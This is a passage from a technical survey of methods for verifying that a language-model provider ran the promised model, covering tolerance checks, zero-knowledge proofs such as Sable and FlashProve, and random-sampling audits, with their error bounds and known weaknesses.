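Attention first computes a score for each pair of tokens, then takes the exponential of each score and uses the results as weights in a sum. *Slalom*'s method would compute the exponentials on the protected processor. For a 6,000-token prompt, one part of one attention layer can have 36 million scores, and moving them back and forth between the GPU and the protected processor takes too long. VeriAttn computes the exponentials on the GPU. They are real numbers, so the next matrix product no longer has the integer inputs that an exact test needs.

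The protected processor checks that product with the Gaussian test. If E contains the exponentials, V the values to be summed and U the GPU's answer, it draws a secret vector w and tests whether every entry of E(Vw) − Uw is within the tolerance. For the exponentials themselves, it uses the rule that multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. If y₁, y₂, … are supposed to be the exponentials of the scores s₁, s₂, …, then for any secret whole numbers a₁, a₂, …,

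log(y₁^a₁ · y₂^a₂ · …) = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + …

The processor tests this equation with a tolerance too, and computes one logarithm per row instead of thousands of exponentials. The proof assumes that the GPU's answer cannot depend on the secret numbers.

To set the tolerances, Chen, Zeng and colleagues run the GPU honestly, record the largest difference that rounding causes in each check, and double it. They then repeat each check ten times with independent random values. On Qwen3-14B, they tested four checks (two for reading a 6,000-token prompt and two for generating text), each in 1,000 trials with injected faults and 1,000 honest trials. The checks caught every fault, rejected no honest result, and took between a nineteenth and an eleventh of the time needed to recompute the same operations. VeriAttn produced the first token of an answer 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as a *Slalom*-style system on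 6,000-token prompts.

Each injected fault changed a randomly chosen number by 0.01 or by 1% of its size, whichever was larger. The trials are good evidence about accidental errors of that size, but they don't cover smaller errors or errors chosen by an adversary.

Chen, Zeng and colleagues also tested whether tolerated rounding affects the model's answers. They generated 100 tokens with each of four models and compared the results with ordinary inference. The most probable token was the same at every position, and no logit differed by more than 0.0031. However, the GPUs in these runs were honest, and an attacker controlling a GPU could shift results by the full tolerance in whichever direction was most useful.

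### TAO: a limit for every operation

Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) did test what an adversary could achieve within the limits in *TAO*. Their system needs no protected processor and works across different kinds of GPU, but other parties must be able to rerun the model. It uses two kinds of limit for each operation in a model, such as a matrix product or an exponential.

The first kind comes from the mathematics of rounding. When a computer adds n numbers one after another, the error is at most about (n − 1)ε times the sum of their absolute values. The error can get that large only if every rounding errs in the same direction. If the rounding errors are independent and average zero, a bound of about 4ε√n times the same sum holds with at least 99.93% confidence. For 4,096 numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, the worst-case factor is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ and the probabilistic factor is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.

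The second kind of threshold comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs per model on four types of Nvidia GPU and compared each operation's outputs between every pair of GPU types. For each of several percentiles of the difference, they took the highest value across all pairs and inputs and multiplied it by three to set the threshold. These empirical thresholds therefore limit the typical error as well as the largest one. For the two transformers they tested, measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

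The thresholds become important when somebody disputes a result:

1. The model's owner publishes commitments to the weights, the list of operations and the thresholds.
2. The provider runs the model, returns the answer and posts a commitment to it. If nobody objects within a set time, the answer stands.
3. A challenger reruns the model. If its output differs by more than the thresholds allow, it opens a dispute.
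4. The provider divides the computation into parts and commits to the values entering and leaving each one. The challenger picks the first part whose output exceeds the thresholds, and they divide that part again.
5. When one operation remains, with inputs that both sides accept, the provider loses if its output is outside the theoretical bound.
6. If the output is inside that bound, a committee reruns the operation and votes using the empirical thresholds.

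With two parts per round, disputes took 11 to 13 rounds for the four models tested. Narrowing down the dispute took the challenger 0.39 to 1.24 times as much arithmetic as running the model once. In undisputed runs, the settings TAO needs slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3%.

In the attack study, the adversary knows the model, the input and all the limits. It adds a small change to the output of each operation and uses gradients to search for changes that stay within the limits but make the model choose a particular wrong class or token. Yao and colleagues sorted the possible targets into five groups by how far they trailed the correct choice. For each input, they attacked one random target from each group. The table gives the range of success rates across the five groups.

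| Model | Worst-case bounds | Probabilistic bounds | Empirical thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text) | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-152 (images) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B (text) | 6.4–12.6% | 0.6–2.4% | 0% |

The worst-case bounds are mathematically correct, but on BERT-large an adversary could stay within all of them and still change more than half of the answers in the easiest group. The proof behind the bounds covers only completeness, meaning that honest results pass, so it doesn't limit how much damage an adversary can do while staying within them.

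The empirical thresholds caused no disputes in 1,000 honest runs and stopped all 1,250 attacks on each model, even when Yao and colleagues loosened them threefold. But this protection depends on a committee with an honest majority. Without one, the client has only the looser theoretical bounds.

### The trade-off

Every check of this kind measures a difference and rejects the result if that difference exceeds a limit, τ. It can therefore reject an honest run because of rounding alone, or accept an altered result whose difference is at most τ. Lowering τ may catch more altered results, but it may also reject more honest runs. A limit avoids both errors only if every alteration that matters produces a larger difference than any honest run.

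Even rare false rejections can be a serious problem, because one answer needs many checks. Suppose a model has 40 attention layers and the client checks each layer once for every token in a 100-token answer, for a total of 4,000 checks. If each check had a 1-in-1,000 chance of wrongly failing, independently of the others, the client would reject about 98% of honest answers. A test of 1,000 honest trials, like VeriAttn's, would still produce no failures about 37% of the time. A provider who relied on such a check would need far more honest trials or a wider tolerance.

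New hardware can also loosen the thresholds. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an unfamiliar chip or software version may exceed the empirical thresholds and cause disputes over honest results, so they recommend recalibrating for each new configuration. TAO uses the largest difference found across all pairs of devices, so adding a device to the same calibration can only raise the thresholds, and any increase also gives an adversary on the other devices more room to cheat. Separate thresholds for each configuration would avoid this, but the client would then need to know which hardware the provider used. Bit-for-bit reproducible inference removes the trade-off because honest runs no longer differ.

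### When an accepted error is harmless

A tolerance limits the error in one operation, but a user cares about the final answer. Connecting the two would require a bound on the combined effect of all the errors the checks accept, assuming that an adversary chooses them. Suppose these errors can change each logit by at most B. If the model always picks the token with the highest logit, its choice will stay the same whenever that token leads every other by more than 2B. If the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, each token's probability can change by at most a factor of e^(2B), or about 0.6% when B = 0.003.

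Neither system has such a bound. Yao and colleagues decided against carrying their theoretical bounds through the whole network because they consider it impractical for deep models. Their attack study is the best available substitute, but failing to find an attack does not prove that none exists. VeriAttn's figure of 0.0031 comes from honest runs, so it is not a value for B. Attacks on Qwen3-8B under TAO's unloosened empirical thresholds narrowed the gap between the correct token and the adversary's target by about 0.8 logits on average. The two systems check different operations, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a difference of more than a hundredfold is a good reason not to judge the effect of tolerated errors from honest runs alone.

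The attacks on Qwen3-8B failed partly because the targets started far behind. The five groups cover the model's whole vocabulary, and even in the closest group a random target trailed by about 18 logits on average. The study therefore provides little evidence about positions where two tokens are nearly tied and a much smaller change is enough. Yao and colleagues recognise that tolerated differences can flip a close choice, and suggest fixing a tie-break rule in advance, such as taking the first of the tied tokens in alphabetical order. This makes most close choices predictable, but the rule requires a cutoff for what counts as a tie, and two honest runs can fall on opposite sides of it.

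Convincing evidence would also have to cover whole answers. The study of Qwen3-8B tested only one next token, but in ordinary use each token becomes part of the input for the next. An adversary who can change one word in a thousand can choose the word that reverses a recommendation or alters a line of code. With a proven value of B, a client could accept every token that leads the runner-up by more than 2B and recompute only the close ones on its own equipment. Training has no comparable lead to measure, because accepted errors enter the weights and affect every later step.

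## Proofs that cover every step of an inference

The checks on matrix products leave part of the work to the client. In *Maverick*, the client needs the public weights to prepare its test and computes all the steps between the products itself. With a cryptographic proof, the provider does that work instead. It runs the model in exact integer arithmetic and returns the answer with a proof of every step. The client can check the proof without the weights, and the check needs no tolerance because the arithmetic is exact. As of late 2026, such proofs exist for models with tens or hundreds of billions of weights, but producing one usually takes tens of times as long as running the model.

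### From a computation to equations

The usual first step is to write the computation as an arithmetic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications in a finite field (Peng, Zhao et al., 2025, *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*). The prompt and the answer are public. The weights and the intermediate values form the witness, which only the provider has. The provider must prove that it has a witness satisfying every equation in the circuit.

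Matrix products fit this form directly, but rounding does not. Suppose the model divides 45 by 8 and rounds the result to 6. The circuit can test this with the equation

45 + 4 = 8c + r,

where c is the rounded result and r is a remainder between 0 and 7. Only c = 6 and r = 1 meet both conditions.

An equation can also hold modulo a prime but be false for ordinary integers. For example, 10 × 12 equals 19 modulo 101. Each equation therefore needs bounds that keep both sides below the prime. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, uses a prime near 2³¹ because GPUs handle numbers of that size quickly. One entry of a matrix product in the model can already approach 2²⁹, so the margin is small.

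For exponentials and similar functions, the provider proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table. The same method can prove that a remainder lies in its allowed range. Sable's table has about 67 million rows, and a proof for 4,096 tokens requires 108 billion lookups in it.

### Fixing the values and combining the equations

Before any random test, the provider commits to the witness. In Sable, it first encodes the values with an error-correcting code, as *Maverick* does with the weights. It then uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value that looks random, to hash the encoded values in small groups. It hashes those results together and continues until a short list remains, which is the commitment. To change a value later without changing the list, the provider would have to find two inputs with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do for a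 good hash function.

The client could now ask for every value and test every equation, but this would take at least as much work as running the model. A random combination reduces the equations to one. Let eᵢ be the difference between the two sides of equation i, so that every eᵢ should be zero. The client picks random multipliers ρᵢ and tests whether

ρ₁e₁ + ρ₂e₂ + … = 0.

If some eᵢ is not zero, the test passes with probability at most 1/|F|, by the same argument as for Freivalds' test. Practical systems compute all the multipliers from a few random numbers, which raises the bound to n/|F| for 2ⁿ equations.

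The client still has to check a sum with billions of terms, and the sum-check protocol lets it do so without adding them up.

### The sum-check protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced this protocol in 1990. It proves the sum of a polynomial's values over all points whose coordinates are 0 or 1. Take

g(x, y) = 2x² + 3xy + y,

with arithmetic modulo 101. The values at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the server correctly claims that the sum is 9. The protocol then has these steps:

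1. The server adds up over y alone and sends s₁(x) = g(x,0) + g(x,1) = 4x² + 3x + 1. The client checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 1 + 8 = 9.
2. The client picks a random number, say 5, and computes s₁(5) = 116, or 15 modulo 101. The server must now justify 15.
3. The server sends s₂(y) = g(5, y) = 16y + 50. The client checks that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = 50 + 66 = 116, which is again 15.
4. The client picks another random number, say 7, and computes s₂(7) = 162, or 61. It accepts if g(5, 7) is also 61, which it is.

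Suppose the server claims that the sum is 10. The true s₁ would fail the first check, so the server has to send a different polynomial, such as 4x² + 4x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 10. At x = 5 this gives 20, but the true value is 15, so the server starts the second round with another false claim. It can then send 21y + 50, which passes that round's check but gives 96 at y = 7. The client computes g(5, 7) = 61 and rejects. With these false polynomials, the client accepts the wrong sum only if it draws 0 in one of the two rounds, which happens about 2% of the time.

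The error bound follows from the fact that two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. In each round, a false claim turns into a true one with probability at most d/|F|. Over n rounds the total is at most

nd/|F|,

which is about 4% for n = 2, d = 2 and |F| = 101. Real systems use much larger fields. Sable builds each random number for the sum-check from four numbers modulo its prime, which gives a field of about 2¹²⁴ elements. With 30 rounds and d = 3, the bound would be about 4 × 10⁻³⁶.

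Thirty rounds are enough for a sum of about a billion terms because each variable stands for one binary digit of a term's position in the list. In the last step, the client can't compute g on its own because g depends on the witness, so the provider states what the committed values contribute at the random point and uses the commitment to prove it.

For a matrix product C = AB, the protocol turns a claim about all of C into a claim about one random combination of its entries, and then into claims about A and B. Those become claims about the previous step of the model, so the proof starts at the answer and works backwards to the prompt. The provider needs far less arithmetic to prove a large product than to compute it. Solberg finds that almost all the proving work goes into commitments, table lookups and the other equations instead.

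### Replacing the client's questions with a hash

A proof for 4,096 tokens in Sable uses about half a million random numbers. The process would be slow if the client had to wait for a message from the provider before sending each number over a network. Nobody else would have reason to trust the outcome either, because the client and provider could have agreed on the numbers beforehand.

Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published a way around this in 1986. The provider computes each random number itself by hashing everything it has sent so far. The client repeats the hashing to confirm that the provider used the right numbers. The proof is then a file that anyone can check at any time.

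The drawback is that a dishonest provider can privately change a committed value, hash again and check whether the new random number happens to hide the error. Its chance of success grows in proportion to the number of attempts. An error probability of one in two billion, as in one round of Freivalds' test with a prime near 2³¹, is small enough for a client that draws its own random numbers, but offers little protection from a provider that can make billions of attempts.

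Proofs of this kind therefore need much smaller error bounds. According to Solberg's soundness theorem, a provider that evaluates the hash Q times gets a false result accepted with probability at most about Q × 2⁻¹⁰³. Even with 2⁶⁰ evaluations, the chance is about one in ten trillion. Part of this margin comes from a puzzle that makes the provider search through about a billion hash values before it learns which 153 places in the commitment it must reveal. Without the puzzle, the bound for one attempt at this step would be 2⁻⁷³.

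### Keeping the weights secret

A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing except that the statement is true. Formally, someone without the witness could produce a simulated proof that nobody can tell from a real one. A language model provider can therefore keep its weights secret, publish a commitment to them, and prove that each answer came from those weights. Freivalds' test cannot do this because it needs public weights.

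Sable leaves out the extra work that secrecy requires, such as mixing random numbers into the commitment and the messages. Each proof reveals a few more encoded weights at random positions, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would let a client recover all the weights by solving linear equations. The system is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public.

*NanoZK* hides both the weights and the intermediate values from the client, though not the prompt from the provider.

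### What the systems of 2026 can prove

In 2024, zkLLM could prove inference for models with up to 13 billion weights. Its largest reported run took 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens on an Nvidia A100 chip.

*NanoZK* uses a separate proof for each layer of the model and links the proofs through hashes, so that the output of one layer must be the input of the next. The layers' error bounds add up to at most 102 × 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁷, for 32 layers. The proofs are small, at about 83 kilobytes for a model with 12 layers, but proving is slow. Proving a complete layer of width 128 took 94 seconds on one processor. The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, has 124 million weights and 12 layers of width 768. Its estimated proving time is about 14 minutes on one GPU, or 2 minutes on twelve, extrapolated from the smaller measurements.

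*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) generates proofs for complete answers from GPT-2 and from Gemma 3, a newer model from Google. The system combines sum-check with table lookups and proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3. Checking takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the proving over several machines raises the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute.

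Sable, released in November 2026, handles much larger models on a single GPU. The table gives Solberg's measurements. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token.

| Model | Tokens | Proving time | Compared with running the model | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 50 times | 135 MiB | 18.8 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 41 times | 346 MiB | 40.2 s |
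| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | 121.8 s | 53 times | 165 MiB | 26.5 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | 84.7 s | 17 times | 106 MiB | 20.2 s |

The figure of 17 for Qwen3-30B-A3B looks better than it should because Solberg's software generates text slowly with that model. The first proof in the table costs 6.4 cents at public GPU rental prices. Per weight and token, Sable needs 40 to 64 times less proving time on Qwen2.5-32B than zkLLM did on its largest model. Some of that gain comes from a newer GPU, and zkLLM also kept the weights secret.

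The largest model covered by such proofs so far is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which proves that an answer came from a committed model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Merbaum and colleagues cite 58.8 seconds to prove the next token and about 21 seconds to check it. FlashProve is zero-knowledge, and its proofs are only about 19 megabytes.

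These systems prove different statements. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the most probable one after the given text. Solberg notes that it does not check random sampling and that a reply cut short passes as a shorter reply. A Sable proof covers every token of the reply and the rule for when to stop. If the model samples at random, the proof also covers each draw, which uses a starting value that depends on a number from the client. Covering the draws matters because the compiler bug in Claude occurred in that step.

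A proof is hard to justify when the weights are public and the client only wants to check its own answers. *Maverick* requires no extra computation from the server, and its client can check tokens as they arrive. Proofs are more useful when the weights are secret or when a third party has to check an answer later.

Two related approaches come later: proofs of sampled steps, such as Song (2026) presents in *FlashProve-Next*, and proofs of training.

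### The proved model may not be the advertised one

Sable proves the output of an integer version of the model, with weights and most inputs to matrix products rounded to 8 bits. Solberg compared this version with the original 16-bit version of Qwen2.5-32B and with FP8, a common 8-bit format for serving models. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

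| Version | Perplexity, compared with the original | Same most probable token as the original | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | – | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| FP8 | +0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Sable's integer version | +8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

The integer version is only slightly worse on both tests, but would choose a different next token about one time in seven. So a valid proof doesn't show that the original model would have given the same answer. The client has to decide from measurements like these whether the integer version is an acceptable substitute. FlashProve has the same limitation. Its most probable token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

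The provider also has to serve the integer version. It cannot answer with the ordinary model and prove the integer one afterwards, because a single different token changes all the text after it. Serving the integer version need not be slow. With one user at a time, Solberg's software generated 27.5 tokens per second, compared with 25.3 for standard software running the FP8 version. With 32 users, it reached 79% of the FP8 speed.

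More precision would bring the two models closer but slow down proving. About a third of the loss on Qwen2.5-32B comes from rounding two of the inputs to attention to 8 bits. Solberg estimates that using 12 bits would make proving 30% slower at 4,096 tokens and 68% slower at 16,384.

### An equation left out is not checked

The proof shows only that the witness satisfies the equations in the circuit. In the rounding example, suppose the designer forgets to require that r lie between 0 and 7. Then c = 5 and r = 9 also satisfy 49 = 8c + r, so the provider can claim that 45/8 rounds to 5. The error bound does not rule this out, because every equation holds. Trial runs with an honest provider would not reveal the omission.

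Solberg demonstrates the problem on a small test model. The complete system rejects a proof with a false value in a normalization step, but accepts the same proof when one bound is missing from both the proving and checking programs. The final version of Sable also includes two range checks per layer that close such gaps.

An encoding that is sound for a short text can also fail for a long one. Sable's lookup method adds one fraction for each value it looks up and compares the total with a sum over the table. In arithmetic modulo p, adding the same fraction p times gives zero, so p copies of a value that isn't in the table would not change the total. A proof for 16,384 tokens requires more than 300p lookups. Sable prevents this problem by splitting the lookups into groups, each smaller than p.

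Omissions like these are common in practice. *SoK: What Don't We Know?* (Chaliasos et al., 2024) collected 141 vulnerabilities in implementations of SNARKs, a widely used family of short proofs that need no exchange of messages. Most of the flaws in circuits were missing constraints, which shows that an implementation can be unsound even when its protocol is sound. Most SNARKs then in use served blockchains rather than AI, so the survey does not give an error rate for the systems above.

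Computer-checked proofs can remove some of this risk. FlashProve includes proofs, checked in Lean, that its protocol is sound, complete and zero-knowledge. Those proofs don't cover the C++ and GPU programs that run the protocol, and its developers have only tested those programs. Sable's soundness proof is not computer-checked. Solberg identifies one step, about testing the commitment, that combines published theorems in a way no single published theorem covers, though the calculated margin for that step is large.

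### When a real hash replaces a random function

The bounds for proofs that use Fiat and Shamir's method assume that the hash behaves like a perfectly random function. Cryptographers call this assumption the random-oracle model. No real hash function is random, since anyone can read its code. Researchers had long known of protocols that are secure in this model and insecure with every real hash function, but those protocols were designed to fail.

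In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found the same failure in a standard proof system based on sum-check. For any hash function, they could construct a circuit and an accepted proof of a false statement about that circuit. They also showed how to rewrite any circuit so that it computes the same function but lets a prover prove a false statement about it. The security of such a system can therefore depend on how the equations are written, even if they describe the right computation.

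In one reply, Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed a modified version of Fiat and Shamir's method that includes a new kind of computational puzzle, and proved that it resists the known type of attack in an idealised model. A simpler precaution is to keep the provider from choosing the circuit, because the attack depends on a specially constructed one. Sable's rules already require this for another reason. The client must get the circuit's description from a public registry, and anyone can recompute the registry's entries for public weights.

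The 2025 attack uses a kind of circuit that an ordinary transformer does not contain, so the result does not show that anyone can forge a proof from the systems described here. But this reasoning covers only known attacks, whereas the bound for Freivalds' test needs no assumption about hash functions when the client draws the random numbers.

### Hash functions and elliptic curves

The commitments in Sable and FlashProve rely on hash functions. *NanoZK* also uses a hash function, but its soundness depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute too. That is, it should be infeasible to find the number k from a point P on an elliptic curve and its multiple kP. The commitments in zkLLM also use elliptic curves, but ones that allow pairings.

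A large quantum computer could compute these logarithms, so *NanoZK* was never meant to be secure against one. A more immediate concern arose in early December 2026, when the US National Security Agency reported "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). AI companies had told the government about them. British officials confirmed an undisclosed problem but saw "no immediate threat".

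The official warnings gave no technical details. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, identifies elliptic-curve cryptography as the affected system. So does a New York Times report that Tangermann (2026) summarises in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*. According to that report, Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October and OpenAI reproduced it in November.

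In late October, researchers in Bochum publicly posted an algorithm for elliptic-curve discrete logarithms that runs on ordinary computers, as kjfriedo reports in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*. Its running time is sub-exponential, so it grows more slowly with the size of the curve than an exponential method's. That growth rate alone does not determine how long an attack on a curve of practical size would take.

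*NanoZK* uses a curve called Pallas. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) notes that no public paper explains what is wrong with the widely used curve P-256, or how far the weakness extends to other curves and to pairings. Public information is therefore not enough to tell whether a provider could forge a *NanoZK* proof. A provider that could compute discrete logarithms on Pallas could open one commitment to different values, and the bound of 3 × 10⁻³⁷ would no longer apply.

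An attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them once the encryption is broken, but breaking a proof system later does not make an answer that a client has already checked false. It does weaken old proofs as evidence for a third party, unless a trustworthy record shows that they existed before anyone could forge them. This is a problem for audits, one of the uses *NanoZK* is designed for.

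The reported weakness does not affect the bounds for *Maverick* and *2G2T*, which hold even against a server with unlimited computing power. It also gives no direct reason to doubt Sable or FlashProve, since their proofs do not use elliptic curves. The weakness does give a client that needs a proof good reason to choose one based on hash functions, although the client must then store megabytes for each answer instead of kilobytes.

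## Checking a sample of the provider's work

Even with the most efficient systems, proving every step of an inference takes tens of times as long as running the model. A client can reduce that time by checking only a random sample of the steps. Sampling is likely to catch a provider that gets much of the work wrong, but it will often miss one that gets only a little wrong.

### The sampling formula

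Suppose a share σ of the provider's work is bad and the client checks k randomly chosen parts of it. Each choice lands on good work with probability 1 − σ, so all k choices miss the bad work with probability

(1 − σ)ᵏ.

The table gives this probability for a few cases.

| Share of bad work | 3 samples | 30 samples | 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | about 1 in a billion | practically zero |
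| 10% | 72.9% | 4.2% | about 1 in 50 trillion |
| 1% | 97.0% | 74.0% | 4.9% |

The formula doesn't include the total amount of work, so thirty samples protect a client equally well whether the computation has a thousand parts or a trillion. This makes sampling attractive for large models. But the client needs many more samples when a smaller share of the work is bad. For a 95% chance of noticing bad work, the client needs 5 samples if half the work is bad, 29 if a tenth is, and 299 if a hundredth is. If only one part in 10,000 is bad, 300 samples find it about 3% of the time.

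*Maverick* samples too, but its error-correcting code spreads a single wrong entry over about half of the encoded answer. *Seal, Then Sample* points out that the record of a model's run has no such code, so an error in one part doesn't spread to the others. A stronger proof for each selected part doesn't help if the client doesn't select the part with the error.

### FlashProve-Next: 105 samples from each pool

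Song's FlashProve-Next, released in November 2026, applies the formula to a provider that keeps its weights secret. The provider answers with its ordinary floating-point software while added code records the values entering and leaving each matrix product and attention step. The provider then commits to this record and proves that a random sample of the steps is correct. For each sampled step, the proof recomputes the output from the recorded inputs, allowing for the rounding error that one step can cause. The provider therefore doesn't have to serve an integer version of its model, which Sable and FlashProve require.

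The samples come from three pools: the computation on the prompt, the computation on the generated tokens, and the choices of those tokens. Separate pools are necessary because generation can be a small part of the computation. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, generation accounts for about 5%, so a provider that generated the whole answer with a model that needs less computation would make only 5% of a single combined pool incorrect.

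The default threshold is σ = 0.5, with 105 samples from each pool. If at least half of the work in a pool is bad, one draw misses all of it with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The provider computes the draw itself by hashing its commitment, so it can alter the commitment and try again. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the lifetime of the service. The chance that any of them succeeds is at most

2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹,

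or about one in two trillion. Song reserves an equal allowance for failures elsewhere in the proof, which brings the total to 2⁻⁴⁰.

If a random number from an outside source limits the provider to 2³⁰ attempts, and the client accepts a total error probability of 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million), 51 samples per pool are enough.

The theorem guarantees nothing below the threshold. Song warns that at the default setting a provider may skip just under half of the work in a pool on every response and still be accepted. The samples catch more than the theorem guarantees, because any bad step among them makes the proof fail. By the formula, if 49% of the work is bad, one draw of samples misses all of it with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³¹. If 10% is bad, a draw misses it about once in 64,000 times, and if 1% is bad, about a third of the time. A one-in-64,000 chance is still little protection against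 a provider that can retry freely.

A client that wants a guarantee about smaller shares needs more samples:

| Threshold σ | Samples per pool | Samples in total | Proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

Song chose the default on the assumption that the usual ways of saving money spoil far more than half of the work. In tests on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits pushed 68% of the computation outside the tolerance. FlashProve-Next also counts a step as bad if steps shortly before it were bad, which raises the figure to 100%. The figure was also 100% for serving another small model instead, and at least 97% for skipping every other layer. This evidence is limited because it comes from six prompts on one small model. The rule about earlier steps also goes back three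 levels in these figures but only one in the first complete proof.

Song says the guarantee also does not cover small changes to the text after the provider has done the full computation, shortcuts in attention that are indistinguishable from rounding (which can save considerable computation on long texts), or cheats designed around the check's internal rules. Even checking every step would not remove the effect of tolerated errors. *Seal, Then Sample* cites a construction by Or Zamir in which small deviations at each layer steer a network's final result.

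Honest providers passed all the final calibration tests, which covered about 1.85 million matrix-product and expert-layer blocks on five models. In an earlier test using the default settings of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, 2,268 of 3,024 honestly computed rows in one model exceeded the allowed rounding error, by up to 31 times. This happened because PyTorch added partial sums with fewer bits than Song had assumed. The stricter settings reduced serving speed by 1.2% to 2.7%.

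These proofs are still slow, even with sampling. The full 315-sample proof for a short exchange with Qwen3-0.6B took 65 minutes, about a thousand times as long as generating the response. A later version with 153 samples took about 9.5 minutes on a larger GPU, roughly 100 times as long as generation, and checking the proof took 11 seconds. Relative to running the model, this is slower than Sable, which proves every step but does not keep the weights secret. Because the proofs take so long, Song suggests that providers prove at most 1% of their responses, which adds another layer of sampling.

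### Committing before the draw

The formula applies only if the client's choice of sample does not affect which parts are wrong. A provider that knew the sample in advance could do only the sampled parts properly, and one that could edit its record afterwards could fix the errors in them. So the provider must commit to the whole record before anyone draws the sample. Freivalds' test has the same requirement.

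*Seal, Then Sample* divides a run into chunks, roughly two for each block of the model, and has the provider commit to the values at every boundary between them. The provider then proves a few randomly selected chunks, along with the chunks that touch the prompt and the answer, which are always proved so that the provider cannot attach the proof to a different answer later. These fixed chunks don't protect the middle of the computation, because a provider can perform the last step correctly on invented intermediate values.

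Measurements on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, show how much overhead each level of coverage adds. The run has 47 chunks, two of them fixed.

| Random chunks proved | Time to commit and prove | Proof size | Chance of selecting one bad chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5 s | 75.5 KiB | 0% |
| 2 | 159.1 s | 1.25 MiB | 4.4% |
| 5 | 276.8 s | 1.77 MiB | 11.1% |
| 10 | 324.7 s | 5.08 MiB | 22.2% |
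| all 45 | 1,256.1 s | 25.98 MiB | 100% |

With Llama-2-70B, the prototype proved three random chunks out of 161, plus the two fixed ones. Committing and proving took 21 minutes, and checking, which was done without the weights, took 46 seconds. The integer computation that produced the record took another 13.5 hours on a CPU, for a context of only eight tokens. If exactly one of the 161 chunks is bad, this sample has a 3/161 (1.9%) chance of including it. A client would need 37 independent audits of the same fault to have an even chance of finding it, and 160 to have a 95% chance.

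If the detection rate is low, the fine must be large to compensate. At a detection rate of 3/161, it must exceed about 54 times the provider's gain from cheating if the client audits every response, and 537 times if the client audits one in ten. These figures are for a single bad chunk. Replacing a long stretch of the computation would affect many chunks and be much easier to catch. With eight bad chunks, 20 random samples have about a 66% chance of including at least one.

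The sample must also come from a source outside the provider's control. Otherwise the provider can keep changing its commitments until the sample misses the bad chunks. FlashProve-Next uses enough samples to tolerate a huge number of such attempts, but three samples are far too few. One attempt on GPT-2 took 12.5 milliseconds. *Seal, Then Sample* therefore requires a service to record exactly one commitment for each request before an outsider supplies a random number. The provider must not be able to get a new draw by retrying the same request, or to pass by refusing to answer after an unfavourable draw. The prototype accepts an outside random number but doesn't include the service that would enforce these rules.

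Proving several requests together further reduces proving time. One proof covering twelve short requests took 182 seconds, compared with an estimated 1,188 seconds for twelve separate proofs. However, all twelve requests share one sample, so the client gets only one chance to catch a fault.

Even checking all of the provider's work would verify only an integer version of the model, not the 32-bit original. On TinyLlama, the two versions agreed on the most probable token at about 85% of positions. The protocol's developers work for TrueOpen, which plans to deploy it, and they disclose this commercial interest.

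### CommitLLM: opening the record when asked

*CommitLLM* (2026), developed by LambdaClass and the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, can do without proofs because it covers only models with public weights. The Center wanted a method between statistical fingerprints, which a provider can evade, and proofs that take too much computation for a working service.

1. The client prepares a key from the public weights. It contains a commitment to them and secret, precomputed Freivalds vectors for each kind of matrix.
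2. The provider runs the model on its usual GPUs. With the answer, it returns a short receipt that fixes the record of the run, the prompt, the settings, the randomness used to pick tokens and the number of tokens.
3. The client may then ask for particular tokens and layers, and the provider opens the record there.
4. The client checks the opened matrix products with Freivalds' test, recomputes the simple steps between them, and checks that the returned token follows from the model's scores and the agreed settings.

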